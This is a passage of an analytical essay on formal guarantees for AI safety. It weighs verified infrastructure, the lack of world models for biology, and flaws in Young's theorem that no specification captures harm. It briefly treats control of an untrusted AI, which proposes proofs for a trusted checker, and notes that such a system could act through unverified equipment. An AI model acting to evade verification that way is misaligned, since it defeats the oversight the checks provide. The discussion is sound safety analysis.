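Software raises a similar difficulty. A developer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, the developer would need a model of every server the program might contact, including its bugs.

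Supporters of formal guarantees reply that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems. They can design a system so that a proof is feasible, just as the programmer of Act can choose loops with simple invariants. They can also model a bridge or an aircraft wing well without simulating every atom. On this view, engineers should first verify infrastructure such as cryptography, computer hardware and DNA synthesis machines. An untrusted AI could propose a design with a proof, and a small trusted checker could reject the design if the proof failed.

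The last part of the reply has become more convincing since 2024. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries suggest that AI can supply very large proofs when the specification and the model are ready. Dickson's doubts about AI's usefulness therefore look too strong for software. But those proofs rely on a formal model of a processor and an operating system, which people designed and documented. Nobody has a comparable model of a human body, and a faster prover doesn't supply one. A verified DNA synthesizer could reject every sequence on a list of known dangers, but the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. An AI system could also act through unverified equipment.

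### Whether a definition of harm can be complete

Dickson's objection mainly concerns the world model. Young argues that the safety specification is also limited, because no formal specification can completely capture harm.

Young begins with three ways of specifying harm. A list of harmful situations fails because the same act, such as giving chemotherapy, can harm one patient and help another. Predicting harm doesn't help, since checking the predictions requires a definition of harm, and some harms appear only years later. A set of rules can omit a whole category of harm, so a robot might follow every rule and still cause psychological harm that nobody had thought to include.

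He then presents a theorem in terms of information. Let O be the truth about whether a randomly chosen case is harmful, and V the specification's verdict on it. H(O) is the uncertainty about O, measured in bits, and I(O; V) is the part of that uncertainty that knowing V removes. Young's theorem claims that some uncertainty always remains:

I(O; V) < H(O)

His proof has two steps. Harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would lack no information, so there can't be one.

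The first step doesn't follow. Suppose a law defines speeding as driving faster than 50 km/h, and a camera applies that rule with exact measurements. The law is external to the camera, but the camera's verdict is always correct. If half the cars are speeding, H(O) is 1 bit and the verdict removes all of it. To exclude such cases, Young would have to assume that no specification can match harm, which is the conclusion he wants to prove.

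Young supports the theorem with semantic entropy, which measures how much people's interpretations of a word differ. He argues that any ambiguity in "harm" creates uncertainty about O and therefore a gap. But uncertainty about O doesn't imply a gap, since the speeding example has 1 bit of uncertainty and no gap. He presents this part as a conjecture and acknowledges that critics could challenge his assumptions about external reference.

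He also proposes I(O; V)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values meaning better alignment. This measure fails for two simple systems. A system that labels every harmful act safe and every safe act harmful gets the highest possible score, 1, because its verdicts completely determine which acts are harmful. A system that forbids everything never permits a harmful act, but it scores 0 because its verdict carries no information about any particular case.

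Young's example of psychological harm is more persuasive than the theorem. A verifier can prove that a list of harms is complete only by comparing it with an independent definition of harm, and if people had that definition, they wouldn't need the list. This argument doesn't depend on information theory, and the problem would remain even with a better solver.

One reply, which Young discusses, is that doctors treat patients without a complete definition of harm. He answers that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in many more fields. A stronger reply is that a safety specification doesn't have to classify every act correctly. It is enough that everything it permits is harmless:

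∀a ( Permitted(a) → ∀p ¬Harm(a, p) )

A factory can require a saw's blade to stop whenever the guard is open. This rule needs no definition of harm, and a verifier can prove that the saw's software obeys it. People can judge from experience that a stopped blade won't cut anyone. Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones.

Such rules often also forbid harmless or beneficial acts. A rule that a hospital robot must never cut anyone prevents scalpel injuries, but it also prevents the robot from removing an appendix.
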